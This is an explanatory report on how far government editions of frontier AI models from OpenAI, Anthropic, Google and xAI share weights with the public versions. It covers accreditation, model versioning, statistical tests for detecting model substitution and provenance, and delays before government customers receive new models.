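# How much government editions of frontier AI models share with the public versions

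## What the government editions are

Government editions of frontier AI models are products through which AI companies offer public bodies, chiefly in the United States, their most capable language models. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Gov, Anthropic sells Claude for Government and a separate line called Claude Gov, and Google sells Gemini for Government. Microsoft and xAI also do business with government. The customers range from state agencies to intelligence analysts on secret networks. About 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). The US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, says GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, gained more than 1.7 million users in the nine months after its launch in December 2025.

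A buyer cannot tell from the product names how much of an edition is specific to government. Some editions use a model that any business can subscribe to, and differ mainly in the data centre that runs it. In at least one, the company has altered the model itself. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of what a model consists of and what a company builds around it.

### From a request to an answer

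A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of text, compares the model's prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The companies don't disclose the size of their leading commercial models, but Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with such a file and enough processors can run the model without the company that made it.

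When a user sends a request, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through successive layers of calculations with its weights, and the last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for the weights. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights stay fixed throughout, so a conversation can change them only if the company later trains on the transcript. OpenAI rules this out for its federal customers in *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

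A working product adds several layers to the weights, and a vendor can change most of them without changing the weights. The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message, such as an instruction to answer formally or to avoid a subject. External filters are separate software, often a second, smaller model, that screens inputs or outputs. The application is the part the user sees, including the chat window, file uploads and an administrator's console. The cloud host owns the machines, and the contract sets out what the customer may do with the product.

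Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests. Any copy of the weights therefore includes its effect, whereas a filter stays on the vendor's servers. The two are easy to confuse because the user sees much the same thing in both cases, a request that fails.

OpenAI's deal for the defence department's classified networks has all of these layers. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, with no copies of the model on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the filters itself and can update them. The contract restricts using the models for domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff. OpenAI's only commitment about the weights is that it will not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It does not say whether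 the weights are otherwise the same as the public ones.

### Fine-tuning and accreditation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as intelligence reports or text in a rare language. This changes the model's weights, usually only slightly, and produces a new file. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file instead. Grounding means fetching relevant documents when a request arrives and adding them to the text the model processes, which changes no weights. A vendor can describe either fine-tuning or grounding as adapting the model to an agency's needs.

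Accreditation covers the environment a model runs in. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses cloud services for federal civilian use against a Low, Moderate or High baseline. High, the strictest, is for unclassified data whose exposure or loss could do severe damage. The defence department uses its own Impact Levels, from IL2 for public or barely sensitive data to IL6 for data classified Secret. IL5 covers the more sensitive kinds of controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still requires specific safeguards, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Officials now also refer to an IL7 for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

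Neither scale rates a model. Anthropic writes in *Claude for government* that "AI models are software components, not cloud services," so authorisation depends on the service through which an agency buys Claude. Anthropic's programming interface (API) has no FedRAMP authorisation. GovCloud, the region that Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps for US government work, offers Claude at FedRAMP High and, for some models, IL5.

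### The products in December 2026

OpenAI's government range has changed a good deal since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) presented a version of the ChatGPT application that an agency installs in its own Microsoft Azure cloud, running GPT-4o, then the company's flagship model. Five months later OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, a programme that brought together ChatGPT Gov, the company's existing government partnerships and a limited offer of "custom models for national security". In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, so agencies could use ChatGPT at that level without hosting anything. In late November 2026 OpenAI still offered ChatGPT Gov as the self-hosted choice on Azure, but left it out of the accreditation table that covers its newer government services.

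The defence department has its own edition, ChatGPT Mil, which went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI had promised "a custom version of ChatGPT" with model-level and platform-level safeguards, but did not say whether the weights would also be custom.

The department has wanted a model of its own. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) published a contract document, released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which the department sought a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later told the reporter to disregard the confirmation.

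Anthropic has two government products with nearly identical names. Claude for Government is the company's desktop application, connected to servers in a FedRAMP High environment run by the software firm Palantir. It uses commercial models, which usually arrive shortly after their public release. Claude Gov is a set of models that agencies reach through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting AI models. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced them as custom-built for agencies in classified environments, with changes that include fewer refusals when classified material comes up. Despite its name, ChatGPT Gov is the counterpart of Claude for Government, not Claude Gov.

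Models on classified networks are not always customised. Anthropic is piloting Claude for Government for classified use. In September 2026 its head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that Mythos and Opus, two lines from its general range, would be available "on the high side", meaning in classified environments. Her remarks, reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026), do not make clear whether agencies would get the standard versions or altered ones.

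*Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), written by the head of Google's public-sector business, describes a bundle of search, ready-made agents, Gemini models on the company's accredited commercial cloud, and Vertex AI, a companion service on which agencies can tune or ground models themselves. xAI's product reached GenAI.mil on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. The department first called it "xAI for Government", but the finished edition is named Grok for Government and sold by Starshield AI, another Musk venture.

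Microsoft appears mainly as a host, since ChatGPT Gov runs on its Azure OpenAI Service. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also announced that Microsoft and seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. The agreements permit deployment but do not establish that anyone is using the models yet.

| Vendor and product | Intended users | Host | Highest data sensitivity | Does the vendor say the model is customised? |
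|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Gov | US agencies that want to host it themselves | The agency's own Microsoft Azure cloud | Depends on the agency's set-up; OpenAI mentions FedRAMP High and IL5 | No; OpenAI launched it with the commercial GPT-4o |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT FedRAMP and API FedRAMP | Agency staff and developers | OpenAI, with a separate government address for the API | FedRAMP Moderate | No; OpenAI offers all its flagship commercial GPT models |
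| OpenAI: API and Codex (a coding agent) in GovCloud | Agencies with more sensitive work | AWS | FedRAMP High, IL5 | OpenAI mentions no customising |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Mil | Defence department personnel | Government cloud, through GenAI.mil | IL5 | OpenAI calls the product custom, without mentioning the weights |
| OpenAI: classified deployment | Defence department | A cloud that OpenAI does not name | IL6 and IL7, by agreement | OpenAI says only that the models keep their safety training |
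| Anthropic: Claude for Government | Federal, state and local agencies, and contractors | Palantir | FedRAMP High; classified use in pilot | No; Anthropic supplies its commercial models |
| Anthropic: Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI | Agencies building their own tools | AWS or Google | FedRAMP High; IL5 for some models on AWS | Anthropic mentions no customising |
| Anthropic: Claude Gov | National security agencies | AWS classified regions | Secret (IL6) and Top Secret | Yes; Anthropic calls the models custom |
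| Google: Gemini for Government | Federal agencies, including the defence department | Google's commercial cloud | FedRAMP High; IL5 on GenAI.mil | No; Dahut mentions only tuning by the agencies |
| xAI / Starshield AI: Grok for Government | Defence department personnel | No named host; access through GenAI.mil | IL5 | The Department of War mentions no customising |
| Microsoft: Azure OpenAI Service and a classified-network agreement | Agencies on Azure; defence department | Microsoft | IL6 and IL7, by agreement | The Department of War mentions no customising |

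In the last column, "custom" covers very different amounts of change. A custom GPT, which employees can build in ChatGPT Gov, is a commercial model with stored instructions and perhaps some files, and its weights are unchanged. A custom version of ChatGPT might differ from the public one only in how the application is arranged. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls the Gemini on GenAI.mil the department's "special version", but the only special feature he mentions is its IL5 clearance, which is a property of the hosting. Claude Gov is the clearest case of a vendor claiming a difference in the models themselves, including better command of particular languages and dialects.

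The number of people still using Claude Gov is uncertain. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The defence department insisted on being allowed all lawful uses, designated the company a supply chain risk and began to remove its models. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors by 10 September 2026 and that he expected the rest to follow within the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld one of the designations on 25 September. That designation does not bind other federal agencies, and Anthropic still lists Claude Gov for classified work, but the company has not published a list of its remaining users.

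Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 to businesses and also put it into Claude for Government. An intruder who copied the public model's weights would also have the weights used in government, including whatever refusal training they had absorbed. The copy would not include the system prompts, the filters or the agencies' own documents, which are stored separately.

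## What it means for two deployments to run the same model

Fable 5.1 has the same weights in its commercial release and in Claude for Government, but few other pairs of products are related so simply. People use "the same model" for two copies of the same weights, for a model and a customised version of it, and sometimes for products that share little more than a name.

We can write a deployment as a pair (θ, c), where θ is the weights, as before, and c is everything else that shapes the answer: the numerical precision of the stored weights, the system prompt, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. A second deployment can relate to the original in six ways, listed here from closest to most distant.

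| Degree of sameness | The second deployment | What a holder of the original weights knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical deployment | (θ, c) | Every probability it computes, for any input |
| 2. Same weights, served differently | (θ, c′) | All the weights; the serving set-up only by guesswork |
| 3. Fine-tune | θ′ = θ + δ, where δ is the effect of further training | The starting point and the arrangement of layers, but not δ |
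| 4. Sibling | θ′ = β + δ₂, where the original is θ = β + δ₁ and β is a shared base | Roughly where the other model lies, since both started from β |
| 5. Distilled model | New weights, usually fewer, trained on answers from θ | What the other model learned to imitate, but none of its numbers |
| 6. Namesake | Weights from an unrelated training run, under the same brand | Little beyond what the public knows about the vendor |

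Identical deployments assign the same probabilities to possible next tokens, but they rarely produce identical text because the choice of tokens is partly random. Someone with the model's weights file can therefore privately test how a deployment is likely to respond to any request, as often as they like. They can also read the model's internal calculations, which paying customers never see.

Serving the same weights differently can change almost nothing or a great deal. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 February 2026, GPT-5.2 began to run about 40 per cent faster with its weights unchanged. A long system prompt changes the answers far more, and nobody can work out its wording from the weights. Numerical precision is easier to guess because engineers use only a few standard formats.

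If one model is a fine-tune of another, someone with the original's weights lacks only the changes. If the vendor trained a small add-on file and left the main weights alone, that person has all the weights except those in the add-on. The overlap is harder to define for siblings, which a vendor makes by pretraining one base model on general text and then training it separately for two purposes, such as a public chatbot and a tool for analysts. The chatbot's weights are the sum of the base weights and the changes from its later training, and only the vendor has the two parts separately, so someone with the chatbot's weights cannot recover the base. Vendors seldom disclose whether they built a fine-tune or a sibling. Anthropic's description of Claude Gov as custom-built would fit either.

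Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, usually to get similar behaviour at lower cost. OpenAI describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice model from July 2026, as distilled. A distilled model may have a different number of layers from the original, in which case the two models' weights can't be compared number by number.

Models with the same family name may not share weights. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day, and its announcement distinguishes them by capability and cost but doesn't explain how their weights are related. Terra could be distilled from Sol or trained independently.

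The ranking is based on weights, and behaviour doesn't always follow it. After months of further training, a model can behave less like its parent than two lightly adjusted siblings behave like each other. Experiments are needed to measure how well attacks transfer at each distance.

### Moving names, old snapshots and compressed files

Some product names point to a new model every few weeks. OpenAI's "chat-latest", which developers can call through the API, points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed that model on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and recommends a fixed model for production work. Google has "auto-updated aliases" that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. Whether another deployment runs the same model as one of these names therefore depends on the date. A copy of the weights behind chat-latest made in early June would have matched exactly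 until 24 June. After that, its similarity to the current version would have been unknown, since OpenAI's entries don't explain how each new snapshot relates to the last.

Similar names can also follow different rules. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that the newer, dateless names move along with each release.

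The opposite problem arises when one cloud keeps a snapshot that another has dropped. Microsoft scheduled the GPT-4.1 snapshot of 14 April 2025 to retire from its commercial Azure cloud on 14 October 2026, and from Azure Government a year later. Microsoft's policy for the government cloud doesn't readily explain the gap. Under that policy, retirement dates match the commercial ones, 18 months after launch, with an extension if the replacement model arrives late. On the published timetable, agencies can still run a model that commercial Azure customers can now use only as a fine-tune. The two deployments once shared their weights, and the government one hasn't changed.

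Government and public deployments can also run different models because releases and retirements happen on different dates. Microsoft retired the first GPT-4o snapshot from Azure Government on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists it as available on the company's own API until 23 October. Microsoft moved many of the government deployments to GPT-4.1 automatically, so an agency could end up with different weights behind the same application without doing anything. Agencies got GPT-5.6 on 9 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog, two months after its commercial release. During those two months, no model in Azure Government had the same weights as OpenAI's newest public model.

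Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* warns that partners set their own model retirement dates, and AWS gives its customers the same warning.

The last hard case is compression. A host can save memory by rounding each weight to fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the largest Llama 3.1 model from about 800 gigabytes to about 200. The rounded weights are different numbers, but the model still belongs under "same weights, served differently" because the rounding follows a fixed procedure that anyone with the original can repeat. If the host then trains the rounded model further to recover lost quality, the result is a fine-tune.

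Compression can leave detectable traces in a model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of substitution in AI gateways, tested whether a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model could be distinguished from the 16-bit version. On a prompt with many about equally likely answers, the test detected the copy in 42 per cent of queries. At that rate, about 72 queries are enough to catch a host that uses the copy for one request in ten. On a prompt with fewer plausible answers, the detection rate was 6 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

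### What vendors and hosts can check

Anyone who has both weight files can check in minutes whether they are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A mismatch doesn't show how the files differ, because a light fine-tune, a compressed copy and an unrelated model all produce one. Repackaging the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. Only the vendor and the host have the files, so nobody else can compute the hashes.

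Everyone else starts with documentation. Anthropic promises that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform, which would include Amazon's government region as well as Anthropic's own API. It also promises never to change the weights behind a model ID, but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. Anthropic therefore guarantees the same θ but not the same c. Microsoft likewise fixes a model's weights once it is generally available, and offers no preview models in Azure Government.

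These are strong commitments. A company that broke them would risk its contracts, and using one frozen file is also the simplest way to run a service. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that tens of thousands of servers loaded the same unchanging file. But a promise about a model ID helps only if the vendor discloses which ID it has deployed.

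### Testing whether two deployments behave alike

Outsiders who can query both deployments can also compare the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out a method for checking whether companies that sell access to open models such as Llama are quietly serving an altered version.

The tester sends the same prompts to a reference copy, P, and to the service under test, Q, several times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, a function k counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

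MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ two answers from the service, and E the average over such pairs. If P and Q are the same distribution, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from one source, and the expression is zero apart from chance. To learn how large chance alone can make it, Gao and colleagues drew both samples from the reference 1,000 times and recomputed it.

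The simulations used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and collected ten answers of at most 50 tokens to each. The test counted a version as altered when its value exceeded 95 per cent of those produced by chance. The altered versions were either compressed or watermarked. Watermarking skews the choice of tokens to leave a hidden statistical mark. The test detected these versions with a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. After only 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave detectably different continuations of Wikipedia text, though the fine-tuning had included no similar text.

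Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They raised the threshold to at least 99 per cent and, to be lenient, flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity failed every time, and one of its Llama services was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect outputs. (Liang co-founded Together, one of the audited companies, and its services all passed. He disclosed the connection.)

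The test checks whether two deployments behave identically, so it can flag a new system prompt as readily as a new model. This is a serious drawback for government editions. A vendor that runs its commercial weights behind a system prompt written for civil servants could fail the test, and that failure would not be evidence of custom weights. *AgentProv* (2026) documents that text-based tests falsely flag honest providers as having swapped the model when they have only added a system prompt. It instead compares how often the model chooses each available tool in a set of test situations, ignoring the wording of its responses. This comparison detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tried.

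*API-TAIL* (2026) counts a range of ordinary configurations as legitimate because honest providers have no single standard way of serving a model. On 26 honest services, its test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. In the harder case, where a provider answers only one request in ten with a cheaper model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

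Passing a test of this kind is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The test flagged supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini services on mathematics and science questions, but the paper cautions against treating a pass as proof that the models match, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

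### Testing whether one model descends from another

A buyer who suspects that a "custom" model is a lightly altered commercial one needs a different test, one that tolerates differences and looks for family resemblance. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple version. They give the suspected parent f and the suspected child g the same T random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and compute

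μ = (number of prompts on which f and g choose the same next token) / T

A high μ alone does not show that g descends from f, because all competent models agree on some continuations. The test therefore also computes μ for a set of control models known not to be the parent, and it identifies g as a descendant of f only if f agrees with g significantly more than every control does. A statistical correction for the many comparisons keeps the overall risk of a chance false positive at 5 per cent. On more than 600 public models, 90 to 95 per cent of the parentages it identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real ones.

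The correction accounts only for chance agreement. Two models that learned from similar data may agree often without being related, and heavy fine-tuning can obscure a real relationship. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origins.

The test's results depended heavily on prompt format. When Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran the same test on 770 pairs of models in *Stemma*, it scored 0.556, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the suspect models expected a chat format that the base models didn't use. When both received plain text, the score rose to 0.988.

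Their own method avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions. From a pool of 3,000, it selects 40 on which the source model picks the same wrong option by a wide margin, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely picks that option. Models derived from the source model tend to repeat these mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen model repeated 39 of its parent's 40 answers, while an unrelated Qwen model repeated 10. Across the 770 pairs, the method identified 87.8 per cent of related models and wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated ones. With varied system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, it did slightly better, at 93.5 per cent.

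That robustness makes it the best of these tests for a government edition with its own prompts and documents. But Zhang and colleagues count compressed copies, fine-tunes, siblings and distilled models all as relatives, so a positive result rules out an unrelated model with the same name but can't distinguish an exact copy from any of these relatives. Building the set of questions also requires the source model's raw scores for each possible next token, which for a closed model, in practice, are available only to the vendor or someone who has stolen the model file. The largest models in the study had 14 billion weights, and the method has not been shown to work equally well on the far larger commercial ones.

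*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, usable only by a model's developer, of whether another model derives from it. Language models remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If a suspect model tends to remember the developer's training examples better the later they were presented, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of open models, the probability of so close a match by chance was about one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases.

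### Why outsiders can't test a classified deployment

All of these output tests require someone to send their own prompts and collect the answers. This is often difficult even with ordinary commercial services. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors typically see a fixed user interface and control neither the sampling nor the logs. Unclassified government editions also check eligibility, so a researcher without an agency account can't send any prompts.

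Outside researchers cannot compare a model on a classified network with its public version. Microsoft, for instance, expanded the AI models in its Secret and Top Secret clouds in January 2026, according to C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). Those clouds have no connection to the public internet, their users need security clearances, and the models' answers stay on the network.

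An employee with clearance could run Gao and colleagues' test, which needs only 250 answers from each deployment. The employee could collect the public model's answers beforehand and bring them in. A mismatch would not show whether the cause was a custom system prompt or custom weights, and the employee might not be free to publish the result.

Vendors could publish a hash of each deployment's weight file without revealing anything about the weights. Outsiders would still have to trust that the vendor had computed the hash from the file that is running.

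## Editions that run the commercial model unchanged

In most cases, agencies that use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for unclassified work almost certainly get the vendors' commercial models. Outsiders can rarely test this, so the evidence comes mostly from documents and varies in quality.

The strongest evidence that a government edition runs the commercial model is an explicit statement from the vendor. A matching identifier, the exact string (such as gemini-4-argon) that a developer puts in a request to choose a model, is somewhat weaker evidence. A vendor that uses the same string for government and commercial customers is probably running the same weights for both. Without either kind of evidence, one can only infer that the model is unchanged, usually because an announcement uses a familiar model name and mentions no changes.

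### Claude for Government

Anthropic makes the plainest statement, telling agencies on a support page from July 2026 that Claude for Government "is updated with our latest commercial model releases". On its current product page it is slightly more guarded, promising new models "typically" and "shortly after their commercial release". The product page lists the custom Claude Gov models as a separate product for classified environments, and Anthropic mentions no change to the models in Claude for Government on either page. It has also published a commitment to identical snapshots on every platform, so the weights could differ only if it had broken that commitment.

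The word "typically" leaves room for Anthropic to deliver a model late or skip one. Employees may also use an older model than their agency has bought, since administrators choose which models each person can use. Administrators can also set default instructions for the departments below them, so two agencies with the same weights may get differently worded answers.

Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) says that the government desktop program builds on the application that commercial customers use, and that agencies get new features on the same schedule. This doesn't show that the model's weights are the same, because a vendor could connect the same application to any model.

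Agencies can also rent Claude through Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud. AWS's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a single model ID, anthropic.claude-fable-5-1, for the commercial regions and both government ones, which is the best evidence that they run the same model. AWS may route commercial requests to data centres anywhere in the world, but it offers no worldwide routing in GovCloud. AWS's (2026) GovCloud announcement adds that Anthropic's extra rules on data retention and safety review for Fable 5.1 apply wherever the model is offered. Anthropic would have had less reason to apply the same rules to a separate government version.

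### ChatGPT Gov and OpenAI's newer services

ChatGPT Gov is the hardest of OpenAI's products to classify because it is an application without a model of its own. It launched in January 2025 with GPT-4o and many features of ChatGPT Enterprise, including saved conversations, file uploads and an administrator's console, and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied. Agencies host it on Azure, in either the commercial or the government cloud, so they can use only the models that Microsoft offers there.

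Those models have changed completely since the launch. Microsoft scheduled the last GPT-4o snapshot to retire from Azure Government on 1 October 2026 and named GPT-4.1 as its replacement. Until mid-2026, the newest model on Microsoft's government list was GPT-5.1, a snapshot from November 2025. Microsoft then added GPT-5.6 (*Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026). An agency with ChatGPT Gov in the commercial cloud could have had that model two months earlier, when Microsoft (2026) released it there.

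The models in Azure Government are very probably the commercial ones, because Microsoft lists the same names and version dates in both clouds, for example gpt-4.1 (2025-04-14). It is less certain which of them ChatGPT Gov's own interface supports today. OpenAI named only GPT-4o at launch, so the current line-up is an inference from what Azure hosts.

OpenAI has been more explicit about the services it runs itself. Its government API offers all the "flagship" GPT models in the commercial API, along with a cybersecurity line called Daybreak. It doesn't yet offer specialised models for life science, images, live conversation, speech or transcription. OpenAI doesn't define "flagship", and its rule for which models to include has changed. In July 2026 it promised on its help page to offer the latest model family, including the smaller variants and new snapshots as they appeared, but excluded older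 models, which commercial developers could presumably still call.

Ordinary government staff get the same models through ChatGPT Enterprise. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that everyone at the Department of Health and Human Services can use several GPT-5.6 models, including Sol at different levels of reasoning effort. The article also dates the first FedRAMP certification of a government version of ChatGPT to January 2025, which is probably a mistake, because OpenAI was still working towards accreditation for ChatGPT Enterprise that month and announced it only in April 2026.

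AWS also offers OpenAI's models in GovCloud under their commercial names. It added GPT-5.4 in June (AWS, 2026) and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in August (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The announcements describe these as OpenAI's frontier models and mention no government variant, which suggests, but does not confirm, that GovCloud runs the commercial models unchanged.

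### Gemini for Government

The evidence that Gemini for Government runs Google's commercial models comes from the model identifiers and from how Google's cloud works. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists eight Gemini models, from gemini-4-argon down to gemini-3.1-flash-lite, by the same identifiers as its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for commercial developers.

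The guide also lists thirteen Claude models as built-in choices, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An employee who opens Gemini for Government may therefore be using an Anthropic model. Agencies can add others from Google's catalogue of more than 200 models, but Google does not check whether those deployments comply with government rules.

Not every model in the list is suitable for every kind of data. The guide tracks FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, as well as ITAR and CJIS, the American rules for arms-export data and criminal justice records. In July 2026 Google Cloud said that any of its own models it can serve from data centres within the United States can support FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 without extra settings. These include most generally available Gemini models. Anthropic's accreditation table lists FedRAMP High but not IL5 for Claude on Google Cloud, so a defence office with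 IL5 data would have to get Claude through AWS instead.

Google has rewritten this part of the guide several times. In the 2025 version, it used a single line to list "Generally available Gemini models" as approved for both FedRAMP High and IL4. By April 2026 it named particular models, all authorised at both levels. In each version, the government models are a selection from the commercial catalogue.

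The hosting also suggests that agencies get the same weights as commercial customers. When Google Cloud announced its FedRAMP High authorisation, it described the authorised service as its enterprise platform for hosting the Gemini family. The edition on GenAI.mil also runs on Google's "authorized commercial cloud", according to Google Cloud (2025). To give agencies different weights, Google would have to keep a second set under the same identifier on the same platform. That is possible but would be an odd way to run a service, and Google has never claimed to do it.

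| Edition | Grade of evidence | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Explicit statement | Anthropic updates the application with its latest commercial models |
| Claude in AWS GovCloud | Matching identifier | One model ID covers commercial and government regions |
| ChatGPT and API under FedRAMP | Explicit statement | OpenAI offers the flagship models of its commercial API |
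| GPT models in Azure Government | Matching identifier | Microsoft uses the same names and snapshot dates as in its commercial cloud |
| ChatGPT Gov | Explicit statement at launch, inference now | OpenAI named GPT-4o in 2025; later models depend on what Azure hosts |
| GPT models in AWS GovCloud | Inference | AWS uses the commercial names and mentions no changes |
| Gemini for Government | Matching identifier | Google lists the models by their ordinary strings |
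| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Inference | Google supplies Gemini for Government from its commercial cloud |

### How long agencies wait for a new model

An edition that uses only commercial models may still lack the newest one. The delay has ranged from none to about two months, and it depends at least as much on the host as on the vendor.

| Model | Commercial release | Government availability | Wait |
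|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | AWS GovCloud, 1 September | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Claude for Government, by 9 September | At most 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise under FedRAMP, 10 July | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | AWS GovCloud, 24 August | 46 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government, 9 September | 62 days |
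| GPT-5.4 | 1 June 2026, on AWS | AWS GovCloud, 3 June | 2 days |

The date for Claude for Government is the day Teresa Carlson mentioned Fable 5.1 at a conference, as FedScoop reported, so Anthropic may have added the model earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson gave the one-day figure for GPT-5.6. Health department staff got the models only in late July, so an agency's own roll-out can take longer than the vendor's.

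GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of how the host affects when agencies get a model. OpenAI gave its direct federal customers all three models within a day, while agencies on AWS waited more than six weeks for two of them and agencies on Azure Government waited about nine weeks. OpenAI warns government customers that a commercial release announcement does not necessarily apply to them, but has said it wants to narrow the gap.

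Government customers sometimes get a model before some commercial customers do. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its FedRAMP environment on 27 April 2026. The model became generally available on Amazon's commercial cloud on 1 June, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), so a federal employee with ChatGPT Enterprise could use it five weeks before a bank that bought its AI through Bedrock.

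The most secret networks do not always get new models last. Microsoft brought GPT-5.2 to its classified clouds on 15 January, according to *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026). Months later, GPT-5.1 was still the newest model listed for its unclassified government cloud, while Microsoft's spring documentation shows GPT-5.5 at the head of its commercial list.

AWS creates a different kind of gap because it authorises each model in GovCloud separately, as Anthropic tells its government customers. Bedrock has FedRAMP High authorisation as a service, but that doesn't automatically cover new models. AWS has to get each model running in its government regions and bring it within the authorised scope, and it may finish this for one model weeks before another. An agency therefore needs to check AWS's list of what is in scope as well as the launch announcement.

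The AWS GovCloud catalogue grows model by model, and not always in order of capability. In June, GovCloud customers got GPT-5.4 two days after commercial customers got both GPT-5.4 and the stronger GPT-5.5. AWSInsider (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 came in July. The August release included the Terra and Luna models but not Sol, the most capable of the three.

Paperwork may not be the whole explanation, since GovCloud has at times also offered much less capacity. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) announced a 25-fold increase in GovCloud's usage limits, to 5 million tokens a minute, matching the commercial regions. AWS (2025) had introduced the model there in November 2025, so for about three months GovCloud customers had the same model with a small fraction of the throughput.

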